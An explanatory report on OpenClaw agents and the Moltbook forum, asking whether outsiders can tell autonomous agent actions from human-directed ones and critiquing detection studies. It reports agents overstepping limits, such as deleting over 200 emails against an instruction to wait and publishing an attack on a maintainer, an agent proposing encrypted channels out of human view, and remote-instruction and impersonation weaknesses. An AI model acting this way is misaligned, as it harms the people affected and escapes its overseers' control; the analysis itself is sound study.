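# Autonomous or Human-Directed? What Outsiders Can Tell About AI Agents, and Whether Governance Depends on It

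## What does it mean for an AI agent to act autonomously?

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop and can take actions through it, such as posting to a website, writing code or calling other programs. These agents became popular with hobbyists at the start of 2026. Many of them act in public, but people watching can seldom see whether somebody asked for a given action.

Much of the early observation of AI agents took place on Moltbook. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) describes it as a forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, with people invited to observe. Agents post through a programming interface, and a person who holds an agent's access key can do the same.

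Within days of Moltbook's launch, a post spread widely in which an agent proposed encrypted channels where agents could talk without people reading along. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) mentions news accounts suggesting that agents on the site had asked for such channels. The text of the post fits two explanations. The agent may have been running unattended and made the proposal without anyone requesting it, in which case the post is evidence about what current AI systems do when nobody steers them. Or a person who wanted such a post to exist, for fun, for attention or to advertise something, may have told an agent to write it or typed it under an agent's name, in which case it is mostly evidence about people on the internet.

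### The parts of an agent

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It is a good example because its documentation is public. People install it on their own computers and talk to it through messaging apps such as Signal or Discord. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, explains that unlike a chatbot, an OpenClaw agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running when nobody is talking to it.

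An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct or stop it. The operator connects OpenClaw to a language model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs on its own servers. The model only takes in and produces text, and the loop around it turns that text into actions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software takes in a message, assembles the context (everything the model will read on this turn), calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, passes on the reply and saves a record. A tool is a function the software can run for the model, such as fetching a web page, running a command or sending an email. Each tool's result goes back to the model, which can then request another tool, so one message can set off a long chain of actions. By default, OpenClaw lets a single attempt run for up to 48 hours.

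The model retains nothing from one session to the next. Any continuity comes from text files on the operator's computer, which the software reloads each session. Some hold notes from earlier sessions. Others are configuration files that describe the agent's identity and how it should behave. The best known of these is SOUL.md, the personality file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* assigns tone, opinions, humour and bluntness to this file and operating rules to AGENTS.md.

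New users start with OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template*, which includes the instructions "Have opinions" and, in its current wording, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Its last line begins "This file is yours to evolve", an invitation for the agent to rewrite its own personality. A model tends to follow these ordinary English instructions, but the file alone does not block any action.

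The remaining part is the heartbeat, a timer that prompts the agent at set intervals to look for something to do. Without it, an OpenClaw agent would mostly wait for messages, much like a chatbot.

### One wake-up, step by step

Suppose an operator wants an agent to use Moltbook. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes the procedure. The operator sends the agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent registers an account, and the operator confirms ownership with a post on X. The instructions also have the agent add an entry about Moltbook to HEARTBEAT.md, its checklist for wake-ups. From then on a cycle runs roughly like this:

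1. The timer goes off. OpenClaw sets it to every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. If HEARTBEAT.md exists but is empty, the software skips the run.
2. The software gathers the configuration files and, unless the operator has changed the setting, the earlier conversation. It adds a stock prompt in the place where a person's message would normally go. This prompt directs the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention.
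3. The model reads the checklist and finds the Moltbook entry: if four hours or more have passed since the last visit, fetch a page from moltbook.com and follow the instructions on it.
4. The model requests that page and the software fetches it. Glama's *Moltbook*, a set of third-party notes, lists what comes next: check private messages, check the feed, consider posting if a day or more has passed since the last post, then explore, vote and comment.
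5. The model composes a post, or doesn't. If it does, it requests the tool that sends the text to Moltbook.
6. The model notes the time of the visit in its memory, and the software saves the record of the run.

Nobody typed anything during those six steps. The operator may not know they happened, since OpenClaw's chat window hides heartbeat prompts from the history and the default setting doesn't send the result to any messaging channel. But the same documentation gives a command that lets an operator trigger a heartbeat immediately, with a message attached. So someone who learned that a post came from a heartbeat could not conclude that the operator was away from the keyboard. The saved record, which the operator holds, might settle that.

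### Who wrote the words, who triggered the action, who chose the goal

People who argue over whether a post was "autonomous" are often arguing about different things. The first is authorship, meaning whether a model or a person wrote the sentences. The second is the trigger, which is whatever caused the agent to act at that moment, such as a person's message, a timer or a comment from another agent. The third is the goal the action served, and who chose it.

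The answers can easily differ from one another. If an operator types "write something about private channels for agents", the model writes every word of the post, but a person has supplied both the trigger and the goal. Even strong evidence that a machine wrote the text doesn't rule this out. In the cycle above, the model wrote the words and a timer supplied the trigger, while the goal of taking part in Moltbook came from people. Moltbook worded that goal in the checklist entry and the page behind it, and the operator only let the agent install them. Willison saw a security problem in this, because whoever controls moltbook.com can change what every visiting agent reads.

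ChatBotKit, a different agent platform, hosts a public transcript of a similar run. The agent's standing instruction is to vote, take part, and write a new post or observations. So a person had decided that there would be a post but left the subject to the model.

For the cases of 2025 and 2026, an autonomous action is one that no person requested, dictated or approved at the time. If a person specifically did any of these things, the action is human-directed. Building and configuring the agent does not count as directing the action, and neither definition depends on who wrote the text. A post is human-directed if the operator read the draft and let it go out, even if a model running on a timer came up with the idea and wrote the draft.

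Some commentators set the bar for autonomy much higher. Cobus Greyling, who works at the agent company Kore.ai, holds that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction", which Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes with approval. This is a fair description of the setup, since people create the accounts and write or accept the prompts, but it is wrong as a description of each post. OpenClaw's documentation states that if HEARTBEAT.md is missing, the heartbeat still runs and "the model decides what to do." Greyling's broader point, that an agent playing a part somebody wrote for it is a puppet, depends on what counts as "direction".

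### How much did a person decide?

Several arrangements lie between a person typing under an agent's name and an agent doing what its operator forbade. In an interview with Huamani, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named three kinds of content on Moltbook: human-written, AI-written, and AI-written on a topic that a human had steered. Dividing the range into seven steps is more useful, because operators contribute quite different things to AI-written content.

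| Human involvement | Words | Trigger | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posing as an agent | Person | Person | Person |
| Dictated text | Person | Person | Person |
| Requested topic | Model | Person | Person |
| Standing goal, free choice of means | Model | Timer or outside event | Person, in general terms |
| Persona file only | Model | Timer or outside event | Model, under the influence of the file |
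| Persona file the agent has edited | Model | Timer or outside event | Model, under the influence of a file it partly wrote |
| Action against instructions | Model | Varies | Person, but the action departs from it |

The first three steps count as human direction or imitation of an agent, and the other four count as autonomous in the sense above if nobody approved the particular action.

A person can pose as an agent without using one. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found credentials on Moltbook that would have let anyone with some technical skill post as any agent on the site. Nagli told Huamani that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

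When a user dictates text, an agent does exist, but it only posts the words it is given. The Daily Dot reports on an X user who published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". This is dictation if the user supplied the wording, but it belongs in the next category, requested topics, if they supplied only the theme. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, guessed that operators' prompts ranged from verbatim text through "Post about this sort of topic" to "Post about whatever you want". He doubted that verbatim text could account for everything, because comments arrived faster than people could have written them, but added that any particularly interesting post might still have begun with a human.

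The clearest example of an agent with a standing goal and free choice of means comes from outside Moltbook. An anonymous operator set up an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun and told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, turned down its code, the agent's account published a long article attacking him. In a statement that Shambaugh reprints in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denies having ordered the article or read it beforehand, and says their guidance was typically a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". If that is true, the operator set the goal of fixing software, but no person chose to attack Shambaugh. This is the operator's own claim, though, and Shambaugh takes seriously the possibility that it is false.

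An agent with only a persona file has a character but no assigned task. Such agents are hard to find, because an agent that visits Moltbook has normally also taken on the site's standing instructions. The closest reported case may be the agent that reportedly started a Moltbook forum for "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion. Alexander relays the operator's statement that the agent did this "while I slept". He took this as evidence of real individual agents at work, provided the operator was telling the truth.

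When an agent can edit its persona file, the operator no longer fully chooses even its character. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, as published, opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when those last two lines were added or changed. Other lines, about brevity, swearing and never opening with "Great question", closely match a ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, which users paste in to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. So it is likely that OpenClaw's community came up with parts of this personality, a person pasted them in, and the model wrote the final version. Shambaugh considers two possibilities, that the operator wrote the file or that it drifted through self-editing, and thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

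Action against instructions is unusual on the scale because the operator may be closely involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to", and the agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read. If so, the model no longer had the instruction when it acted, and "disobedience" would be the wrong word. The deletions were still autonomous, because Yue had expressly withheld her approval.

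### Autonomy without consciousness

Whether an action was autonomous does not depend on whether the agent has experiences. It is enough to know what people typed, what they approved, and when. A heartbeat run that ends in a post nobody asked for meets the definition even if the software experiences nothing. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a security firm's study of harmful content on Moltbook, also separates the two questions: "The risk is not that agents are conscious." The firm is worried that agents trust what they read.

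People confuse the two questions mainly because so many Moltbook posts are about machine consciousness. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that he was not surprised by this, since models learn from Reddit threads and science fiction about AI, and an agent that somebody sends to a Reddit-like site will produce something that looks like both. An agent at any of the first six steps on the scale could write such a post. Alexander asked his own agent whether its posts were sincere or an imitation of people. It answered that they were probably some mixture, and he remarked that nobody knows how to interpret that answer either.

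## Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened on Wednesday, 28 January 2026, and was world news by the weekend. Matt Schlicht built it by describing what he wanted to an AI, and boasted on X that he hadn't written a line of the code. By 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first two weeks.

The most widely shared posts were about religion and revolt. The religion Crustafarianism had a website. One agent proclaimed a "Claw Republic" and wrote its manifesto, and others declared humanity obsolete. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* relays a story about an agent with the goal "save the environment". In the story, the agent spammed other agents with green advice, allegedly locked its owner out of all accounts when the owner stepped in, and stopped only when somebody unplugged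 it. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity".

Much of this was discredited within days. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists several popular items that turned out to be fake, including a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen, but the screenshots he was quoting were also fake. Besides mischief, people had a financial motive for making such fakes. Li notes that a cryptocurrency tied to the site rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines were waking up.

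### Three ways to speak as an agent

The easiest way for a person to direct posts is to dictate them to their own agent. Security researchers quoted by The Decoder add that an operator can easily automate and schedule such posts. An operator can also influence posts by editing the agent's personality file. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes how people can adjust an agent to make it more likely to produce something funny or viral, without dictating any particular post.

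Some accounts appear to be the product of this second approach. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, names "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the site. Riegler, one of the researchers, says the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour." The name AdolfHitler makes that likely, but an instruction to behave badly in general is different from an instruction to write a particular post.

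A person who holds an agent's key can also post without the agent. Each post reaches Moltbook as a POST request, a standard message that submits data to a server. The request contains a title, some text and the key, and if the key is valid, the post appears. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook at first did not check who or what had written the text. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got onto the site this way by copying the commands from the instructions meant for agents.

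The same trick works in bulk. 10a Labs found two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that together published 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Most carried the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts, though someone who saw only the feed might have taken the posts for a mass movement. A short script is enough to produce all of these posts.

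The remaining route was a security flaw. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service, and the site's public code contained a Supabase key. That is normal when the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had left those rules out. Researchers at Wiz, who say they were just browsing the site, found the key within minutes and could then read the whole database, including every registered agent's secret key. Someone else could use an agent's key without the agent or its operator knowing.

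They could also change existing posts without any agent's key. Wiz tested this by replacing the text of a live post with a notice about responsible disclosure. Wiz reported the exposed keys at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, found at 00:31 the next morning that posts could still be edited after the first repair, and confirmed the last fix at 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it. Wiz doesn't report that anybody used the flaw to fake a post. But for any post from those first four days, an outside observer could not be sure that the named agent had sent it or that the text had not been changed.

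Moltbook then went offline and reset all the keys. Li reports that the outage lasted about 44 hours and ended at 13:25 UTC on 3 February. Li's paper gives two starting dates, but only 1 February fits that length. 10a Labs also recorded posts late on 31 January, which supports the 1 February date. The reset locked out anyone with a stolen key, but it could not show which earlier posts were theirs.

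Wiz's most quoted finding, from the same database, was that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the ratio overstates how many active agents each person had, because anyone could register agents in a loop without limit and most of them never posted. 10a Labs collected posts from about 39,500 accounts over the first seventeen days, less than 3% of the advertised population. That is two or three posting agents per owner, which is unremarkable for a hobbyist. Owning many agents also doesn't mean directing them, since someone with 88 agents has less time to dictate to each than someone with one.

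### Tracing the famous posts

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to trace the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to his findings, which 9to5Mac reprints, two led to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

The missing post is about the strongest evidence in this affair, although a deleted post would look the same, and Reason writes only that it "may have never existed". The marketing link is weaker. It shows that an owner had a motive to plant the post, but not that the owner did so, because an agent that works on a messaging app has many files that mention the app and may well bring it up unprompted.

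An account can promote its owner's business and still be automated. For example, the agent eudaemon_0 wrote constantly about trust and privacy between agents, and Scott Alexander's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* connects it with an AI privacy app called Claude Connect, so its posts look like advertising. But Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, found pairs of its comments, each more than 500 characters long, that were posted within thousandths of a second of each other, which rules out a person typing them live.

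Stewart's sample was also only three screenshots, which he chose because they had gone viral. If people fake posts to go viral, the fakes will be concentrated among the most viral posts, so problems with all three are weak evidence about the other tens of thousands of posts.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, looked at more of the site, covering about 47,000 posts from the first three days in its brief, *Emergent Adversarial and Coordinated Behavior on MOLTBOOK*. According to Li, the institute found that people could influence content through several channels that the site's design could not close off, and judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether authors were human or AI. In *Let There Be Claws*, an academic study of the site's network of replies, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) came to much the same view. They write that the balance between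 prompting and autonomy "cannot be resolved from public traces alone", and decline to make any claims about where posts came from. Li objects that the institute treated the difficulty of telling human and AI authors apart as a conclusion, and argues that the timing of posts can separate them.

### Judging by the writing

Two groups tried to sort posts by their style, and their results are hard to reconcile.

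Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* scored the 1,000 most popular posts on how likely they were to have been written by a human. A language model's assessment of writing style, structure, "emotional authenticity" and how specific the claims were made up 70% of the score. The other 30% came from simple statistics such as vocabulary variety, variation in sentence length and punctuation density, on the theory that AI text is more even and more structured. Two thirds of the posts were rated as probably human, as were 54 of the 93 posts that Propensity Labs had earlier flagged as power-seeking, meaning posts in which an agent appears to want more influence or autonomy.

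GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, by contrast, classed 117 posts as AI-written (87.3%), 7 as mixed and 8 as human (6.0%), which leaves two unaccounted for. The posts came from a single crawl of the site, and GPTZero classified them with the AI-text detector it sells. The 8 posts it classed as human drew about 42% of all the comments.

Propensity Labs attributed two thirds of the posts it studied to people, while GPTZero attributed 6%. Popularity might explain part of the gap, since Propensity Labs looked only at the top 1,000 posts and GPTZero found that human posts attract more discussion. It can't easily explain all of it. For 6% of posts to make up two thirds of that group, a human post would need to be about thirty times as likely as an AI post to reach the top 1,000, and GPTZero's human posts had only three times the median number of comments (18 against 6). The dates may also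 matter, because GPTZero published after Meta bought the site in March, by which time Moltbook had added a check against people posting by hand. The most likely remaining explanation is that at least one of the two methods is inaccurate on Moltbook posts.

Propensity Labs's scoring is more doubtful. It reports no test of the scoring on posts of known origin, and some of its reasoning is circular. It classifies one author as an AI partly because of "meta/self-referential themes" and jargon such as "Cognitive Cycles", and it counts a message in runes as AI-written partly because the message invites readers to join a swarm. A person pretending to be a rebellious machine would write about the same things. Judging by theme could also distort the finding that AI authors were 1.43 times as likely as humans to produce power-seeking posts, because a post about machines seeking power will tend to look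 machine-written.

GPTZero's sample is small. Even with a perfect detector and randomly chosen posts, 8 out of 134 would be compatible with a true share of about 3% to 11%. If the detector mislabeled one AI post in twenty as human, most of those 8 would be errors, and GPTZero gives no error rate for Moltbook posts. The human post it highlights is in Japanese, which raises the question of how well the detector works outside English. The 42% figure must also depend on a few very busy threads. If every post had drawn the median number of comments for its class, the human ones would have collected about a sixth of the total. GPTZero warns that active threads can skew the engagement numbers.

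### What a text detector cannot detect

Suppose a detector never made a mistake. It would still only establish who composed the sentences.

A manifesto against humanity written by a language model could have reached Moltbook in several ways. An operator may have asked an agent for it, an agent woken by a timer may have chosen the theme itself, or a person without an agent may have generated the text with ChatGPT and posted it with a script. A perfect detector of AI-written text would label the manifesto "AI" in all three cases, but only the agent woken by the timer acted autonomously.

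A verdict of "human" is better evidence of who directed a post than a verdict of "AI". If a person wrote the words, a person most likely decided to post them, unless an agent copied them from somewhere else. Text detection can therefore reveal some human direction but can't show that any post is free of it. If GPTZero's 6% is accurate, it is roughly the minimum share of posts that people directed, and the true share could be many times higher. GPTZero speculates that people who use ChatGPT to sound like AI may be behind the posts that cause the most buzz. That may be true, but its own detector would classify those posts as AI. Propensity Labs acknowledges the same limitation in its own study, noting that people could have generated text with AI and that owners could have given their agents very specific prompts.

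Scott Alexander ran a much simpler experiment. He asked his own agent to take part in Moltbook and found that its comments resembled everyone else's. With one agent and no formal comparison, this was more a demonstration than a study, but it showed that a model readily produces posts like these without anyone dictating them. The experiment can't show how other owners used their agents, and Alexander's own agent took part at his request.

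Platformer judged that much of the site was machine-written, partly because of that experiment and the number of posts. Zenity Labs, a security firm, has some evidence of a different kind that software was using the site. It ran a campaign with embedded links and mapped the requests from agents that followed them. A high volume of posts is good evidence that people weren't typing them, but a person was almost certainly behind the "No more humans" flood, the fastest posting that 10a Labs recorded.

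### A CAPTCHA for machines

One fake from the first weekend was a screenshot of a test to keep humans out, which asked visitors to click a button 10,000 times in under a second. Moltbook introduced a real test for this purpose in February.

An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and Moltbook's version reverses this. When an account submits a post, the site returns a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text, which the account must answer within a short time. A language model can read the garbled text almost at once, but a person needs longer.

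The check makes some kinds of impersonation harder. Someone typing commands by hand now has to solve a puzzle before time runs out, and a crude script like the one behind the January flood would need a language model to solve it. But a person can pass the puzzle to a chatbot, and 10a Labs reports that people can get past the check manually or with a model. The check also doesn't stop the easiest method, which is for an owner to dictate what an agent posts. That agent can solve the puzzle as quickly as one acting alone, since it is the same software. Passing the check shows at most that a language model was available when the post went up.

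Verification sometimes rejects genuine agents too. Lewis reports that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a verification challenge, then reinstated it. eudaemon_0 also recommended a safer set-up to other agents, in which a helper with no access to passwords reads the site and passes on only summaries. Lewis adds that an agent using this set-up would be unable to answer challenges that arrive in the site's content. A security-conscious operator may therefore look more like an impostor.

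Here is how a flawless text detector and the reverse CAPTCHA would treat five ways of producing a post:

| How the post came about | Text detector | Reverse CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it and submits it by hand | Human | Hard to pass without a model's help |
| A person gets it from a chatbot and submits it by script | AI | Passes if the script also sends the puzzle to a model |
| An operator dictates the words to an agent | Human | Passes |
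| An operator gives an agent a topic | AI | Passes |
| An agent posts on a timer, with no request | AI | Usually passes |

The last two rows differ in whether a person asked for the post, and both checks give the same result for them.

### Settings, templates and a few loud accounts

Later papers mostly stopped trying to sort posts into human and machine and instead examined what shapes an agent's output. 10a Labs argues that human-written configuration files make Moltbook's agents closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. It calls this delegated agency, and acknowledges that some operators direct their agents precisely while others leave them a lot of room. Its evidence for any particular agent is thin, however, because the study collected posts and not the configuration files, which sit on the operators' machines. The files may also have changed since a person wrote them.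 Lewis notes that the agent itself, its helper programs or an attacker can revise them.

Some of the influence came from Moltbook and OpenClaw rather than from owners or agents. Moltbook's instruction file suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life", and Li found that posts along the suggested lines drew 4.9 times as much engagement as others. Lewis traces the introspective tone to OpenClaw's stock files, where the default personality begins with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". She thinks this explains the tone better than imitation of philosophical talk online, which tends to be argumentative. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, likewise attribute limits on what agents discuss to their architecture, whereas earlier studies had seen agents learning from one another. If this is right, thousands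 of agents could write about their own existence without their owners asking them to and without arriving at the subject independently.

A few accounts can also make it look as if a whole community shares a culture. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, had a language model code 1,706 posts from April and May for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed or who threatens them. Only 26 of 227 accounts made any, and two accounts produced 44% of them. A second model checked 50 of the posts the first had marked as strong claims and agreed on only 19, so the exact shares are uncertain. Cha and Kim say their data would fit equally well if a few busy accounts had prompts or training that inclined them to make such claims. They treat very high output as a sign of automation (one account averaged a post every 3.4 minutes for fifteen days)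 but say they cannot verify that the accounts are non-human.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, promising "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". The site is still running, and in early June its front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". That label concerns whether a human is behind the account, not how much that human decides.

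Far fewer agents actually post. Cha and Kim counted 202,213 posts from 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May, and the busiest tenth of those authors wrote 78% of the posts. Posts averaged about 13,500 a day, roughly a third of the rate at the end of January.

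## Can the timing of posts reveal a human prompt?

The wording of a Moltbook post can't show whether a person asked for it, but every post also has a timestamp. Li, of Tsinghua University, used the timestamps to try to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The first version of the study is dated 7 February 2026, ten days after Moltbook opened, and Li expanded it later that month. In both versions, Li concludes that the viral stories about conscious, religious and hostile machines were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

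That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Although regular timing is good evidence that software is posting on a schedule, Li's argument depends mostly on accounts that post irregularly, and irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is prompting them.

### Turning a rhythm into a number

When Moltbook opened, its instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at fairly even intervals. People prompt their agents whenever they feel like it, which should make the intervals less even.

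To measure the rhythm, Li used the coefficient of variation, or CoV, of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose an agent makes five posts, with gaps of 3.5, 4.5, 4 and 4 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, so the CoV is 0.09. A second agent posts four times in one evening, an hour apart, and once more 13 hours later. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours and the CoV is 1.3. Because the CoV divides the standard deviation by the mean, it can be used to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

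Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and called everything in between mixed. Li left comments out of the calculation because agents often comment in reaction to others, and ignored gaps under a second, treating them as duplicate submissions.

The expanded dataset has 226,938 posts made up to 10 February by 55,932 authors. Li scored only authors with at least five posts, which left 9,838. Of these, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 29.9% in the mixed group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. The other 46,094 authors, or 82%, have no score.

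The score is also calculated for a whole account. If an agent makes 50 posts on its timer and five more at its owner's request, the score combines all 55, so it can't be used to tell which five the owner requested.

### What changed between the versions

The first version of the paper covered 91,792 posts by 22,020 agents, and Li scored every agent with at least three posts. Li classified 26.5% of them as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Some figures from the first version remain in the expanded version, including in its abstract.

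The higher minimum probably explains much of the change. Three posts give only two gaps, which can easily be similar by chance. Someone who posted at random times would score below 0.5 either 35% or 50% of the time, depending on which of the two usual formulas for standard deviation is used. With five posts, the chance is still 13% or 20%. It shrinks further with more posts, but some of the accounts in Li's autonomous group must be there by chance.

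A more important change concerns the content of posts. Li knew that irregular timing could have causes other than a human prompt, such as an agent's personality or trouble with the computer it runs on. In the first version, Li answered that irregular timing coincided with other signs of human involvement. Accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional material, and their owners more often had X accounts with no followers (28.5% among the most irregular, 18.3% among the most regular). If timing were only random variation, Li wrote, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles."

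In the expanded data, that relationship almost disappears. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 between timing and content, which is not statistically significant. Li also reports 0.04 between timing and ownership. By the test in the first version, this result counts against the method. Li instead concludes that timing and content measure separate things, since an agent can advertise on a timer and a person can prompt an agent to write philosophy. That may well be true, but then content can no longer help show that CoV detects people.

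Another result reversed. In the first version, threads from autonomous accounts averaged more comments than threads from human-influenced accounts (24.8 against 21.8), and Li suggested that agents prefer posts by other autonomous agents. In the expanded version, threads from human-influenced accounts averaged more (24.3 against 14.7), and Li suggested that people write posts to provoke replies. Both explanations are reasonable, but the labels didn't predict either result in advance.

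Li also estimated how fast human influence fades in a conversation, initially putting its half-life at 0.65 replies. The main evidence is that nested replies are much shorter than the posts that start a thread. Threads from autonomous accounts show the same decline, with a half-life of 0.72 replies, compared with 0.58 for threads from human-influenced accounts. Falling word counts are weak evidence of whether a person's idea survives in the replies.

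### Why an agent left alone can look irregular

Li's method assumes that an unprompted agent posts in step with its heartbeat. But Moltbook's checklist lets an agent wake up, check the site and post nothing, which alone can make the timing of its posts uneven.

Suppose an agent posts on each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives:

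CoV = √(1 − *p*)

The score does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. An agent that posts on 90% of its heartbeats scores 0.32, one that posts on half of them scores 0.71, and one that posts on a fifth scores 0.89. Li's autonomous group, which requires a score below 0.5, therefore leaves out any agent that chooses to post on 75% or fewer of its heartbeats, unless it posts at regular intervals, such as once a day.

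This simple model never gives a CoV above 1.0, so it explains the mixed group better than the human-influenced one. Other ordinary events can raise an agent's CoV above 1.0 without a person asking for a post. Lewis lists several: another user mentions the agent, the site limits its requests and it tries again later, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of paid model use.

Moltbook also changed the schedule in the middle of the period Li's data covers. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the recommended interval went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted on every heartbeat for two days before the change and two days after it would have 12 gaps of four hours and 96 gaps of half an hour, which gives a CoV of 1.24. Li's method would class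 this agent as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

The method also has a problem with accounts that post regularly. An agent with a four-hour heartbeat has six chances a day to post, but the median account in Li's autonomous group made 11.3 posts a day, compared with 5.0 in the human-influenced group. Most of the autonomous group therefore can't have been making one post per four-hour heartbeat, which is the behaviour the method was meant to detect.

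A 30-minute heartbeat doesn't explain such even spacing. It gives an agent 48 chances to post each day, so 11.3 posts would mean using about 24% of them, and the formula then gives a CoV of 0.87. Evenly spaced posts at that rate fit better with a timer that somebody set to roughly two hours, with a post nearly every time it fires. Of 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first days, 474 posted nothing after that, and Li suspects that many were experiments their owners abandoned. The group may consist largely of scheduled posting jobs.

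### The shutdown as an experiment

Because the content of posts no longer agrees with the method's results, Li defends the method mainly with evidence from Moltbook's outage in early February. The security breach had forced the site to reset every agent's key, so the restart was a natural experiment, an outside event that might affect the two groups differently. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of scored authors overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

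However, no agent could come back until its owner installed a new key, even if the agent ran entirely on a timer. The order of return therefore shows which owners noticed the restart quickly. An owner who checks Moltbook every hour might still never tell the agent what to post.

Li gives two explanations that can't both be correct. In the introduction, Li says that regular agents had to wait for their operators to notice the outage and log in again. But later in the expanded version, Li reports that 47.9% of authors active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous, and explains this by saying that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. The two percentages could still both be correct, since one covers six hours and the other several days.

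The outage dates are also inconsistent. A 44-hour outage must have started on 1 February, but in the methods section Li dates the shutdown to 17:35 UTC on 31 January, about 68 hours before the restart. Li also gives that time as the cut-off for sorting posts into "before" and "after". If the analysis used that cut-off, the "before" sample is missing about a day of posts from the site's viral peak. Li also counts 101 comments by four very busy accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is correct.

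The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the outage. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, for two days before the outage and two days after it, would have 24 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its mean gap would be 5.6 hours and its standard deviation 7.8 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.4.

The example generalizes. With *n* four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, the CoV is 10√*n*/(*n* + 11), which is above 1.0 for every *n* from 2 to 76. Li's two weeks of data can contain only about 73 four-hour gaps outside the outage. So if the outage stayed in the calculation, every perfectly regular four-hour poster that was active on both sides of it would count as human-influenced.

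The outage could also explain the 87.7%. The accounts that posted within hours of the restart were probably mostly old ones, whose records included the gap left by the outage. Accounts that joined later, or that left before the site went down, had no such gap. The early returners would then look irregular simply because they had posted both before and after the outage. Li has published the code, so someone could check whether this happened.

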